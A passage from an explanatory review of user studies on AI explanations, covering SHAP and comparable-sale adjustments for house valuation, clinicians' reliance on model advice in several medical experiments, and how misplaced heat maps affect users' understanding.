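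With that model, the prediction alone reduced people's average error by 5.96 percentage points. Adding SHAP contributions did not improve on this, with a reduction of 5.88 points. A third version, which also highlighted the factors that gave the model the most information missing from people's own guesses, reduced the error by 6.94 points. With the other model, which did not use the disguised factors, the same display reduced the error by only 5.31 points. The largest contribution in an ordinary factor list may come from something the user has already taken into account.

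*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared SHAP with two kinds of counterfactual explanation for valuations of Dutch houses. One kind showed a single altered version of the house that the model would value at €50,000 less. The other showed ranges of feature values that would lower the valuation by the same amount. Among 236 participants, only those who saw the ranges estimated prices significantly better than those who saw the prediction alone, but the three explanations did not differ significantly from one another. No explanation made people better at predicting the model's output for a new house.

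Factor lists may still change what professionals believe about the market. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) studied 153 people from the real estate industry who estimated listing prices for German apartments. SHAP explanations changed how much weight the participants gave to each factor. The effect was subject to confirmation bias, so an expert with a mistaken view of what a balcony is worth could still hold that view afterward. In a separate study by the same researchers, real estate agents were more willing overall to hand valuations over to an AI system when they could see how it worked.

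### Making the adjustments follow the model

*Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) starts from real sale prices, as valuers do, but takes the adjustments from a predictive model. The method takes a set of comparables already found, by a nearest-neighbour search or otherwise, and gives the more similar ones more weight in the final estimate.

The simplest way to get the adjustments is to use LIME to fit a straight line to the model's predictions around the comparable, then extend that line to the house being valued. This can go wrong when the two houses differ a lot. If the model adds $40,000 for a second bathroom but only $10,000 for a third, a line fitted near a one-bathroom house would add $80,000 for two more bathrooms instead of the model's $50,000.

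Zhang and colleagues instead build what they call a trace, a series of imaginary houses that leads from the comparable to the house being valued. In their main example, the comparable sold for $600,000, and the trace has three steps:

| Change to the comparable | Adjustment |
|---|---|
| Living area, from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 |
| Condition, from 3 to 4 | +$2,800 |
| Distance to downtown, from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$44,800 |

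The resulting adjusted price is about $570,700. Each step has its own straight line, fitted to the model's predictions, so the full path can bend where those predictions do.

Many paths join the same two houses. The software looks for one that minimises a total penalty, which for house prices is

L = F + 10S + 10D + M + E

F is the gap between the trace and the model's predictions. S penalises changing many factors in one step, and D penalises changing the same factor more than once. M penalises reversals of direction, and E penalises steps that change the price by very uneven amounts. These four penalties make the table easier to read, but raising their weights makes the trace follow the model less closely.

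A trace also changes the factors in one order, and a different order could give different amounts, as in the loan example. The $44,800 for distance is therefore the effect of changing distance after the trace has already reduced the house's size and improved its condition.

### What an adjusted price contains

Zhang and colleagues use "faithfulness" for what is elsewhere called fidelity, and measure it by the gap between the explanation's estimate and the model's prediction. The adjusted price on the screen starts from a real sale, though, so it should not always match the model. If the adjustments follow the model perfectly, then

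adjusted price = sale price + (prediction for this house − prediction for the comparable)

Suppose the model predicts $480,000 for the comparable that sold for $500,000, and $485,000 for the house being valued. The adjustments add up to +$5,000, so the estimate based on the comparable's sale price is $505,000. This equals the model's prediction for the house plus the $20,000 by which the model underestimated the comparable's sale price.

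In the income and occupation experiment, users who saw a wrong prediction for a similar person could learn only that the model might be wrong again. A sale price also shows the size and direction of the error, and the adjusted price includes a correction for it. This helps if the houses share an advantage that the model has no data on, such as a quiet street. If a bidding war made the comparable sell for too much, the correction adds that excess to the new house's estimate.

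The main example has a second comparable, and its figures show how far a trace can depart from the model:

| | Comparable 1 | Comparable 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sale price | $600,000 | $710,000 |
| Model's prediction for it | $554,400 | $630,000 |
| Adjustments on the screen, in total | −$29,200 | −$47,700 |
| Adjustments that would match the model | −$49,800 | −$125,400 |

The screen combines the two adjusted prices into an estimate of $620,200, while the model predicts $504,600 for the same house. About $64,000 of the $115,600 difference arises because the model underpriced both comparables. The other $51,000 or so comes from adjustments that don't match the model's own predictions. A user who sees only the two totals can't tell how much of the difference is a useful correction and how much is an inaccurate explanation.

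Zhang and colleagues tested trace adjustments on data about house prices, salaries, energy use, drug sensitivity and crop yields. The resulting estimates were more accurate than those from unadjusted comparables or straight-line adjustments, and closer to the model's predictions. The adjusted comparables also differed less from one another.

Even a faithful trace can show an implausible adjustment. In the example, the $44,800 adjustment is for moving a house about 80 metres closer to downtown. If the model did compute this, the trace gives the user a good reason to doubt the model.

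### Weights, raw sales and adjusted sales compared

Zhang and colleagues then ran an experiment with 330 people recruited online, who estimated either house prices or salaries. Each person saw one to four comparables per case, along with the model's prediction and one of four combined estimates:

| Group | How the screen combined the comparables |
|---|---|
| Raw comparables | Average of the known values, weighted by similarity |
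| Weights | A linear formula fitted to the comparables |
| Straight-line adjustments | Weighted average after adjusting each with LIME |
| Trace adjustments | Weighted average after adjusting each along its trace |

Participants gave a range that they were 90% confident contained the true value. The group with trace adjustments had midpoints closer to the true value (p < 0.0001) and narrower ranges (p = 0.0008) than the other groups. The other three groups did about equally well. Estimates improved when participants had two comparables instead of one, and got worse when they had four instead of three.

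People with trace adjustments may have done better by copying the combined estimate on their screen, which was the most accurate of the four in the earlier tests, rather than by understanding the model better. No group saw the prediction without comparables, so the experiment can't show whether any of these displays work better than the score alone.

The comparison also put weights at a disadvantage, because four comparables at most are too few to determine a linear formula with six factors. In the example shown to participants, living space was worth about $19 per square foot in the formula and about $284 in the trace for the same house. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran a fairer test of weights by showing people those of the model that had made the predictions.

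The narrower ranges are weak evidence of justified confidence. Participants earned a £0.10 bonus when their range contained the true value and extended no more than about 10% either side of it. For a $500,000 house, that is $50,000 each way, but the model's average error on house prices was about $108,000. Participants therefore had a reason to give narrower ranges than they believed were right. The median bonus was £0.60, which corresponds to six successful cases.

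The groups did not differ significantly in how easy they found the displays to use. In an earlier study, 25 students thought aloud while using two or three of the displays each, and several found the full trace overwhelming. Most kept it collapsed but liked having it available. One student was convinced by the adjusted prices after a few practice cases and later felt too lazy to open the trace.

With raw comparables, the students often relied on the closest one or two. One noticed that the model had underpriced all the comparables and raised his own estimate to compensate. An adjusted price makes this correction automatically. When the model had overpriced some comparables and underpriced others, students found the errors hard to use. Some with less technical backgrounds preferred a weighted average of real examples to a list of weights. One student thought it made no sense that the formula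 gave a lot of weight to education for someone with 25 years of work experience.

### Close imaginary houses and distant real ones

The students regarded distant comparables as less reliable, and so did five property professionals whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed separately. Both groups were willing to consider an imaginary house close to the one being valued, although they trusted it less than a real sale. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested close imaginary houses directly against distant real ones.

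The professionals disagreed about whether to use the imaginary houses as evidence. One, who often struggled to find enough comparables, wanted to use them as additional reference points. Another objected that they "lack real market prices and aren't reliable", and that basing the next adjustment on them could add uncertainty. The objection is sound. Every imaginary house on a trace gets its price from the same sale and the same model, so a valuer who added three of them as comparables would be counting that sale four times.

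The professionals liked changing one factor at a time, which matched their usual practice. One also said that a very large adjustment is questionable because it suggests that the comparable is not similar enough. Questioning large adjustments might have helped with the three-bathroom apartment in New York, though neither team tested this. Adjusting the sale price of a one-bathroom apartment by the model's weight would have added $700,000 on a single line for the two extra bathrooms, which is harder to miss than a weight of $350,000 per bathroom.

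## Clinical decisions with a prediction alone or with an explanation

Doctors often have an answer in mind before they see a model's advice, so researchers can measure how much the advice changes their decisions. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports such an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had experience ordering blood products before surgery. They worked through written cases, deciding first on their own and again after seeing a model's advice.

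The advice came in three forms: the result only, the result with a SHAP chart of factor contributions, and the result with the chart and a clinical interpretation. Each form covered six cases, and the researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour any one form.

### How far the advice moved doctors

Their measure of acceptance was the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

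weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a surgeon plans to order 2 units of blood, the model recommends 6, and she settles on 4. She has moved 2 of the 4 units between her plan and the recommendation, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. The weight is negative if she moves away from the advice and above 1 if she overshoots it. If her plan already matches the advice, the formula divides by zero, so these cases drop out of the average.

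| Group | Result only | With SHAP chart | With chart and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clinicians (63) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Faculty (11) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows (9) | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents (43) | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The first row is an average of the other three, weighted by group size. Faculty, the most senior doctors, gave the bare result the least weight but ended up level with the residents, who are still in training, though there were only 11 faculty. The response also varied by department. The 14 emergency clinicians went from 0.43 with the result only to 0.83 with the fullest display. The 20 clinicians in surgical departments went from 0.48 to 0.58, an increase that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.67).

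These figures do not measure whether anyone made a better decision, because the formula does not include the right answer. Suppose the surgeon moves from 2 units to 5 after being advised to use 6, a weight of 0.75. Her error falls from 4 units to 1 if the patient needs 6, but grows from 1 unit to 2 if the patient needs 3. In the second case, adopting the advice in full would have made her error 3 units.

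How much weight the advice deserves depends on how accurate the doctor and the model are. If their errors are unrelated, the weight that gives the smallest average squared error is

best weight = doctor's mean squared error / (doctor's + model's mean squared error)

When the model and the clinicians are equally accurate, the best weight to give the model's prediction is 0.5, which is about what these clinicians gave it when they saw the prediction alone. The weight of 0.73 they gave it with the fullest display would be right if the model's mean squared error were a little over a third of theirs. If the model were less accurate than that, the fullest display would have moved them too far toward its prediction.

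The clinicians' ratings of their trust, the system's usability and their satisfaction with the explanation also rose with the fuller displays. Part of the rise in satisfaction is not informative, because the result-only display had no explanation to rate.

Nobody saw the clinical interpretation without the SHAP chart, so the experiment can't show whether the chart contributed to the last step. Some of the effect may come from text being easier to understand than a chart. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), medical students and members of the public rated explanations from SHAP and from Occlusion-1, a simpler method that removes one factor at a time and records how the prediction changes. They said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more, but when the researchers accounted for format, the only clear advantage was for Occlusion-1 as text over SHAP as a chart.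 This suggests that people mostly preferred the text.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for 16 patients each. Depending on the patient, they saw no advice, the doses other doctors had prescribed, an AI's suggestion, or the suggestion with a simple display of the important factors. The AI's suggestion clearly changed their doses, but the factor display did not add to its influence. How useful a doctor said the explanation was did not correlate with whether it had influenced that doctor's prescriptions.

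### Strep throat by telehealth

In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied whether an explanation improves clinicians' decisions. They asked 121 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who treat patients remotely in the United States to assess eight emergency-department patients. Throat cultures had shown whether each patient had strep, so the clinicians' answers could be checked. For each patient, the clinicians saw the age, sex, symptoms and a photograph of the throat, then said whether the patient had strep and chose between supportive care, antibiotics and a laboratory test.

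For the first four patients, everyone had the Modified Centor Score, a rule that many clinicians already use. It estimates the likelihood of strep from age, fever, swollen neck glands, pus on the tonsils and the absence of a cough. For the other four patients, everyone saw an AI's answer, "positive" or "negative", with one of three additions assigned at random:

- **Performance figures** (39 people): how often the AI is right for patients with and without strep, and how far to believe a positive or negative answer, beside the same figures for a rapid strep test.
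- **Factor contributions** (39 people): bars showing how much redness, pus, enlarged tonsils and a "strawberry" tongue counted for or against strep.
- **Examples** (43 people): four other throat photographs, two that resembled the patient's and had the same predicted diagnosis, and two with the opposite one.

No group saw the AI's answer alone. The AI was also a mock-up, and the researchers made its answer correct for every patient without telling the participants.

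| | Centor score | Performance figures | Factor contributions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on patients with strep | 10% | 62% | 60% | 62% |
| Correct on patients without strep | 75% | 77% | 65% | 90% |
| Agreed with the advice | 42% | 69% | 63% | 76% |
| Stated trust (1 to 7) | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.82 |
| Stated understanding (1 to 7) | 5.20 | 4.68 | 4.97 | 4.82 |
| Wanted a test for patients without strep | 30% | 45% | 51% | 40% |

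The comparison behind the jump from 10% to about 60% favors the AI. For patients who had strep, the Centor display gave a likelihood of 11–17%, which Gomez and colleagues count as correct advice because it was higher than the 5–10% shown for patients without strep. But a clinician who must answer yes or no and sees a 17% chance would reasonably answer no, whereas the AI display showed "positive". The clinicians also saw different patients with the Centor display than with the AI, and always saw the Centor patients first.

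The comparison between the three AI groups is fairer because participants were assigned to them at random. The three groups had almost identical results for patients with strep. For patients without strep, people who saw examples did better than those who saw factor contributions (p = 0.001), though each participant judged only two such patients. Those who saw performance figures scored in between and did not differ clearly from either group.

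Because the AI was always right, agreeing with it was the same as being right. In the examples group, accuracy was 62% for one kind of patient and 90% for the other, which averages to 76%, the same as the rate of agreement. The experiment therefore shows which display led people to follow correct advice most often, but not which would have helped them reject bad advice. The examples give some cause for concern, because the researchers chose similar photographs that had the same predicted diagnosis as the patient. If the AI had been wrong, this rule would have selected photographs that supported its mistake. These photographs therefore could not expose the model's errors, which was the main way similar people helped participants in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

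### Agreeing with advice without trusting it

People agreed with the AI far more often than with the Centor score but said they trusted the AI less. The drop in trust was significant for the groups shown performance figures or factor contributions, but not for the group shown examples. The performance and factor groups also asked for a laboratory test significantly more often when the patient did not have strep. Gomez and colleagues attribute the higher trust in the Centor score to its familiarity and its endorsement by bodies such as the American College of Physicians.

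These results are less contradictory than they look, because a clinician who has only a throat photograph may give the AI's diagnosis for lack of anything better and still not want to treat a patient based on it. She could give her best guess when asked for a diagnosis, then act on her doubts when asked what to do next. A study that recorded only agreement with the AI would have missed those doubts. They matter in practice because they can lead to unnecessary in-person tests, which remove much of the benefit of a remote consultation.

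People's ratings of their own understanding did not match their performance either. Those who saw examples agreed with the AI most and did best on patients without strep, but they rated their understanding of the AI significantly lower than their understanding of the Centor score. Those who saw factor contributions rated their understanding of the two almost equally, with the AI slightly lower, and had the lowest accuracy of the three AI groups. The bars were labeled with signs that clinicians already look for, which may have made the AI seem familiar without helping people judge it.

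### Melanomas and moles

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) compares a prediction alone with a prediction and an explanation. In the study, 76 dermatologists each judged 16 magnified images of skin lesions, half of them melanomas and half harmless moles. They first saw the images with only the model's diagnosis. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images in the same order with the diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation named the visual features dermatologists use to tell melanomas from moles and outlined where the model had found them.

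The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that a dermatologist got right. It rose from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations (p = 0.013). Each dermatologist judged 16 images, so a gain of 2.8 percentage points is less than half an image more answered correctly per dermatologist.

Individual results varied widely around the average. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 scored the same. If explanations made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 34 to 20 would still occur about 8% of the time. Some of those 20 may have had bad luck on one or two images, so the count does not prove that explanations make a quarter of dermatologists perform worse. Years of experience did not predict who would improve.

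The fixed order is a bigger problem, because everyone saw the explanations second, after practising on the same images with the same kind of advice. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which doctors had trouble recognising medical images they had seen before, but a dermatologist can get better at a task, or take more care over it, without remembering the images. A group that saw the bare predictions twice would have shown how much of the 2.8 points came from repetition.

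Agreement with the model also rose slightly. In the cases with eye-tracking data, the dermatologists disagreed with it 109 times out of 753 in the first round and 95 times in the second. The model's balanced accuracy was 86.5% on the larger set of test images that these cases came from, so agreeing with it more often would tend to raise a dermatologist's score even if she had not learned to spot its mistakes. On average, the dermatologists with explanations still scored below 86.5%, so there is no sign of complementary performance.

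The eye-tracking counted fixations, the moments when a dermatologist's gaze settled on a point. With explanations, dermatologists made about 17 fixations per image when they agreed with the model and 23 when they disagreed. The pattern was similar without explanations, with 14 and 20 fixations. This fits Spillner and colleagues' finding that people spend less time on advice they agree with, although eye movements can't show what the dermatologists were thinking.

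An earlier melanoma study by the same group found a smaller, non-significant gain from explanations. It displayed every feature the model detected, including low-confidence ones, while the new study displayed only the highest-confidence explanation. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the shorter display was less confusing and more often correct. They also changed the model and dropped some extra questions, so the two studies don't show which change led to the larger gain.

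### Heat maps for neurosurgeons

For brain scans, most of the improvement came from the prediction. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, review 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. One had 35 neurosurgeons read 25 MRI scans in three successive conditions:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 82.5% |
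| AI prediction | 87.7% |
| AI prediction with a heat map | 88.5% |

The heat map came from SmoothGrad, which highlights the parts of a scan to which the prediction is most sensitive. To reduce speckle, it averages the result over many slightly altered copies of the scan. The prediction raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points. Adding the heat map raised it by another 0.8 points, about a fifth of a scan per surgeon, which was not a statistically significant gain. When the explanation led a neurosurgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

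A heat map shows where the model responded but not what it found there. A neurosurgeon who sees a bright patch over a tumour still has to guess whether the model responded to the edge, the texture or the swelling around it. Chanda and colleagues' melanoma display named the feature, which could explain why it seemed to help more. But the two studies also differ in specialty, task and model, and a gain of 2.8 points is not reliably larger than one of 0.8 in samples of this size.

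Ud Din and colleagues found more direct evidence in studies of different explanations for the same kind of scan, prostate MRI. Ten radiologists gave heat maps low ratings for trust, clarity and usefulness, mainly because the maps highlighted the wrong places. Seven radiologists who used an interactive display based on clinical concepts reported better understanding and scored lesions more accurately. The groups were very small, so the contrast is only suggestive.

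The review lists 23 of the 34 studies that measured decisions as showing a positive effect from explanations. One of its examples is the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, but nearly all of that rise came from the prediction. Comparing an explanation with no AI counts the prediction's benefit as the explanation's. The studies are also small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rate about 60% of them as having a high risk of bias.

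Only one study in the review added AI to routine work in real time. In it, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with heat maps while reading chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Another study gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations for breast cancer images. More detail made the system harder to understand, did not raise trust and lowered diagnostic accuracy compared with the simplest display. In both studies, the explanations may have been sound but come when the clinicians did not need them or have time for them.

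### Searching for similar images

Pathologists diagnose disease from tissue under a microscope, and they often compare a puzzling sample with pictures in an atlas. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (2019), by Carrie Cai and colleagues, describes an early attempt to automate this comparison with a search tool. A neural network retrieved visually similar tissue from past patients, but the similarity was often irrelevant, since two samples may share a colour or texture that has no bearing on the diagnosis. The tool therefore let pathologists refine the search by specifying which kind of similarity mattered to them.

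The pathologists preferred this to an ordinary search and found the images more useful, and their diagnoses were no less accurate. Some used the controls to work out whether a poor result was the software's mistake or their own. The loan officer in the opening example didn't know why the software had grouped the five borrowers together, but a pathologist who can change the grouping has some way of finding out.

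Gomez and colleagues mention a 2020 skin cancer study by Philipp Tschandl and colleagues, in which doctors diagnosed more accurately when the AI gave a probability for each possible disease. Retrieving similar images with known diagnoses did not produce the same benefit.

One experiment separated the effect of similar images from the effect of the prediction. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, but the participants had to judge by eye, which none of them had trained to do.

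Each participant judged 65 images three times, at least a day apart: alone, with the model's estimate, and with the estimate plus an explanation. The model reaches its estimate by comparing parts of the new image with parts of its training images and adding up the similarities. The explanation showed matching parts side by side. The original model used too many comparisons to fit on a screen, so Nicolson and colleagues removed the weak ones from the model itself. Four comparisons then covered 80% of the model's reasoning on average, up from 42%.

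| | Alone | With estimate | With estimate and similar image parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The estimate cut the average error by a third. The explanation cut it by another 1.4 days, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.6). Nicolson and colleagues used a test that treats the two rounds as separate groups of people. Comparing each clinician's results between rounds is more sensitive, and it can be done with the changes they published for the ten individuals. This comparison gives a p-value of about 0.35 and a 95% range from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse, so the experiment can't rule out either a useful benefit or no benefit.

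The model alone was off by only 9.4 days, so everyone would have gained on average by moving closer to it. If the clinicians' errors were unrelated to the model's, the best-weight formula gives a weight of about 0.76 on the advice, based on the published spread of the errors. So in this task, unlike in the blood-product experiment, there is some evidence that giving the advice more weight helped, and that the clinicians still gave it slightly too little.

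### Counting when reliance was justified

Nicolson and colleagues also propose a measure that takes the right answer into account. For each image, they ask whether the model was closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate and whether the clinician then moved towards the model:

| | Model was closer to the truth | Clinician was at least as close |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician moved towards the model | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
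| Clinician did not | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Suppose a fetus is 140 days old, the clinician first estimates 150, and the model predicts 170. If she changes her answer to 160, her weight of advice is 0.5 and the new measure counts this as overreliance. If the model had predicted 145 and she had changed her answer to 147, the measure would count this as appropriate reliance. The measure does not account for the size of the change, so moving by one day counts as much as adopting the model's answer in full.

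Reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images with the estimate alone and 69.2% with the explanation, again not a significant difference. Confidence rose by a tiny but statistically significant amount between those two rounds. That might reflect the explanation or just the third look at the same images.

Six clinicians did better with the explanation and four did worse, with changes ranging from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. One who improved said that seeing which areas the model used had raised her trust and understanding. Another found the comparisons so unhelpful that she lost interest in the model and stopped revealing its predictions, which were usually better than her own estimates. Her average error grew by 4.4 days.

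Clinicians who said the explanations had helped tended to be those who had improved (r = −0.74 between stated helpfulness and the change in error). In the intensive-care experiment, by contrast, stated usefulness did not predict influence. But the correlation here comes from only ten people, and influence on a dose isn't the same as improvement in an estimate. Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand, including age, experience and views on AI, predicted who would benefit.

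Ud Din and colleagues are more positive about examples in their review. In one study they cover, the accuracy of 16 readers rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when they saw similar past cases. The reviewers find the most consistent support for "example-based" methods, but they use that term for counterfactuals as well as similar cases. Their strongest evidence is an experiment with 118 people who saw altered images that would have changed the model's answer. Those participants were not medical experts and did not see similar patients, so the result is little evidence of what a doctor gains from five past cases.

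### What clinicians say they prefer

Clinicians usually prefer factor contributions when researchers ask them to choose between types of explanation. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared three types in a study of 39 hospital nurses and physicians. The study's model estimates the risk that a patient on a general ward will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Each participant looked at five invented patients, based on real ones, whom the model had flagged as high-risk.

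For each patient, participants saw three explanations in random order. One listed the factors that had contributed most to the prediction. A counterfactual showed changes that would have taken the patient out of the high-risk group, such as a lower heart rate and less need for oxygen. An if-then rule gave conditions under which the prediction would probably stay the same whatever the other measurements were. After each explanation, participants rated three statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

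| Statement | Factor contributions | Counterfactual | If-then rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Participants rated factor contributions higher on all three, and the differences were statistically significant, but every average was between "neutral" and "agree somewhat". When participants rated each type of explanation again at the end, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer significant.

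Brown and colleagues also asked people to rank the five factors that best showed the patient was at risk, and let them revise the ranking after each explanation. Factor contributions prompted the most changes, at 0.81 per explanation, compared with 0.68 for rules and 0.54 for counterfactuals. Like weight of advice, this measure of behaviour shows only that the display influenced people, because there was no correct ranking to compare theirs with.

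The factor display also covered at least as many factors as the counterfactual or the rule, because it showed the five largest contributions plus any other factor that appeared in either one. Someone who ranked it highest may have done so because it listed more factors.

Most participants wanted short explanations. Thirty of the 39 preferred to see only the top few factors, and 32 of the 38 who answered preferred a short rule to a complete one. Eighteen wanted to see more than one type of explanation together. Physicians considered explanations more important after using them, while nurses' views did not change. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses follow set protocols more often, so knowing the reason for an alarm is less likely to change what they do next. The study did not include similar cases among the options, so it can't show whether clinicians would have preferred them.

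Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff in Germany about three explanations of one patient's risk of worsening heart failure: a SHAP chart, counterfactuals and rules. Here too, most preferred the SHAP chart, because it was easy to take in, although one of them did not know what a SHAP value was. Participants liked the counterfactuals because these seemed to suggest what to do, and found the rules too superficial.

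Haas and colleagues recognise that this appeal is risky, for the same reason as the sandbox in Colorado. A doctor who sees that a lower blood value would reduce the predicted risk might prescribe a drug to lower the value, even though it may be only a sign of the failing heart.

### Feeling informed and being able to answer questions

All these ratings depend on people knowing what they have understood. One study in Ud Din and colleagues' review tested this with 27 ophthalmologists and six kinds of AI output. The doctors' comprehension varied a good deal from one output to another, and they often overestimated it.

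The wording of a question can also produce a favourable answer. Brown and colleagues asked participants whether an explanation had increased their understanding, which encourages people to credit whatever they have just been shown. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023) instead compared clinicians' ratings of a recommendation with and without an explanation. Adding the explanation made no significant difference to their satisfaction, trust or stated understanding of how the model had reached its answer. Many were already positive about the recommendation alone, and less expert clinicians found it more helpful.

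Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, reviewed 31 evaluations of clinical systems, which typically had fewer than 25 clinicians each. Explanations generally increased clinicians' trust and confidence in a diagnosis, but often added mental effort and did not match how clinicians reason. Greater confidence helps a patient only if the diagnosis is right. Researchers could test whether an explanation has improved a doctor's understanding by hiding the model's next answer and asking her to predict it, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with apartment prices, or by asking her which of several predictions to reject.

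## Whether users notice a wrong explanation or a faulty model

A doctor who looks at a prediction and its explanation may be looking at a wrong prediction, a true explanation of a faulty model, or a false explanation of a sound one. She needs different knowledge to detect each failure:

| Failure | Example | What she would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction | The model gives a low risk to a patient who is about to get worse | Something about the patient that the model lacks or has wrong |
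| True explanation of a faulty model | The list correctly shows that a priest's visit raised the predicted risk | Enough about the subject to see that the factor is a poor guide |
| False explanation of a sound model | The model relied on breathing rate, but the list credits length of stay | What the model actually computed, from a source other than the list |

A factor list can help expose a wrong prediction by showing the inputs. *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* describes a hospital model that came with such a list. Clinicians could discount the prediction if they saw that the patient's recorded breathing rate was inaccurate. They could also allow for information the model didn't have, such as whether a patient was on a breathing machine for long-standing sleep apnoea or for acute respiratory failure. Screeners in Allegheny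 County also used information from outside their model to catch some wrong scores.

*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a real intensive-care model in which a priest's visit strongly predicted death. Such a model can be accurate for years and then fail when the pattern of visits changes. Anyone who sees the visit listed as a factor and thinks about it can spot the problem.

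A false explanation is harder to catch, because the explanation is often all the user knows about the model. Even if a list of factors oddly puts a priest's visit at the top, the doctor can't tell whether the model relies on the visit or the explanation method has ranked it too high. She should doubt the prediction in the first case, but only the list in the second. If a false list names sensible factors, she has no reason to question it.

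### Heat maps in the wrong place

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) lowered an explanation's fidelity by set amounts and measured how well 200 people could predict a simulated model's answers. They invented the task so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge.

Each item was a jagged line of 200 points, made by adding a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B), 30 points wide, at a random position on a randomly generated line. The random line had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added one was hard to pick out. A heat map highlighted the stretch that decided the model's answer but did not show whether it held a peak or a valley, so participants had to look at the line under the highlight to work out the rule.

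Baer and colleagues made the heat map less correct by sliding it sideways without changing its appearance. At 70% correctness, every heat map was shifted by about nine points, so 70% of the highlighted stretch covered the peak or valley and the rest covered a meaningless piece of line next to it. Each participant saw only one level of correctness. They judged 20 practice lines, seeing the model's answer after each guess, and then 20 test lines without feedback. Random guessing would score 50%.

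| Correctness of the heat map | Model's answers predicted | People who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Scores were significantly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. Scores at 55% differed little from those at 70%, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a further drop of ten points. They could not tell whether scores were lower at 85% than at 100%, because the 95% interval for the difference ran from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher. There may be a threshold between 100% and 70%, but four levels are too few to locate it.

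The averages combine very different individual results. With fully correct heat maps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, while many of the others stayed near chance. Someone guessing would get 16 or more right about once in 170 attempts. When the heat maps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. The misplaced heat maps mostly affected people who would otherwise have learned to predict the answers.

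Participants' sense of their own understanding fell much less. With fully correct heat maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% correctness, 40% (about 20 people) still agreed, although only four in that group could state the rule. Ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with test scores when the heat maps were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43) and mostly did not correlate otherwise.

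The people with misplaced heat maps had evidence that something was wrong, because they saw the model's answer after every practice guess and were right only about half the time. Baer and colleagues did not ask whether anyone suspected the heat map, so some may have. But a person who keeps guessing wrong can blame herself, the difficulty of the task or the explanation, and nothing on the screen would show which was the cause.

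People's ability to predict the model also did not always match their ability to describe it. Of the 23 people who predicted well with correct heat maps, 12 stated the rule, nine described a wrong one and two described none. Abstract shapes are hard to put into words, so some of the nine may have known more than they could say. In the 85% group, 17 people stated the rule but only eight of them predicted well, perhaps because the others knew what to look for but looked slightly to one side of it.

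Everyone in the experiment worked with a heat map, so the results can't show whether the worst maps were merely useless or drew attention away from the right place. It is also unclear where real explanation methods would fall on this scale, because their fidelity is hard to measure when nobody knows the true explanation, and different measures can disagree.

### Adding up the bars

Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, studied how people reason from a list of factors to a guess about the model. They first had 20 undergraduates think aloud while guessing a model's label for a case from five factors, such as a wine's alcohol and acidity. Some lists used bars to show how much each factor counted for or against the answer. Others showed only each factor's importance and left out opposing contributions. A third version had no explanation.

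The students used four strategies:

| Strategy | What the person does |
|---|---|
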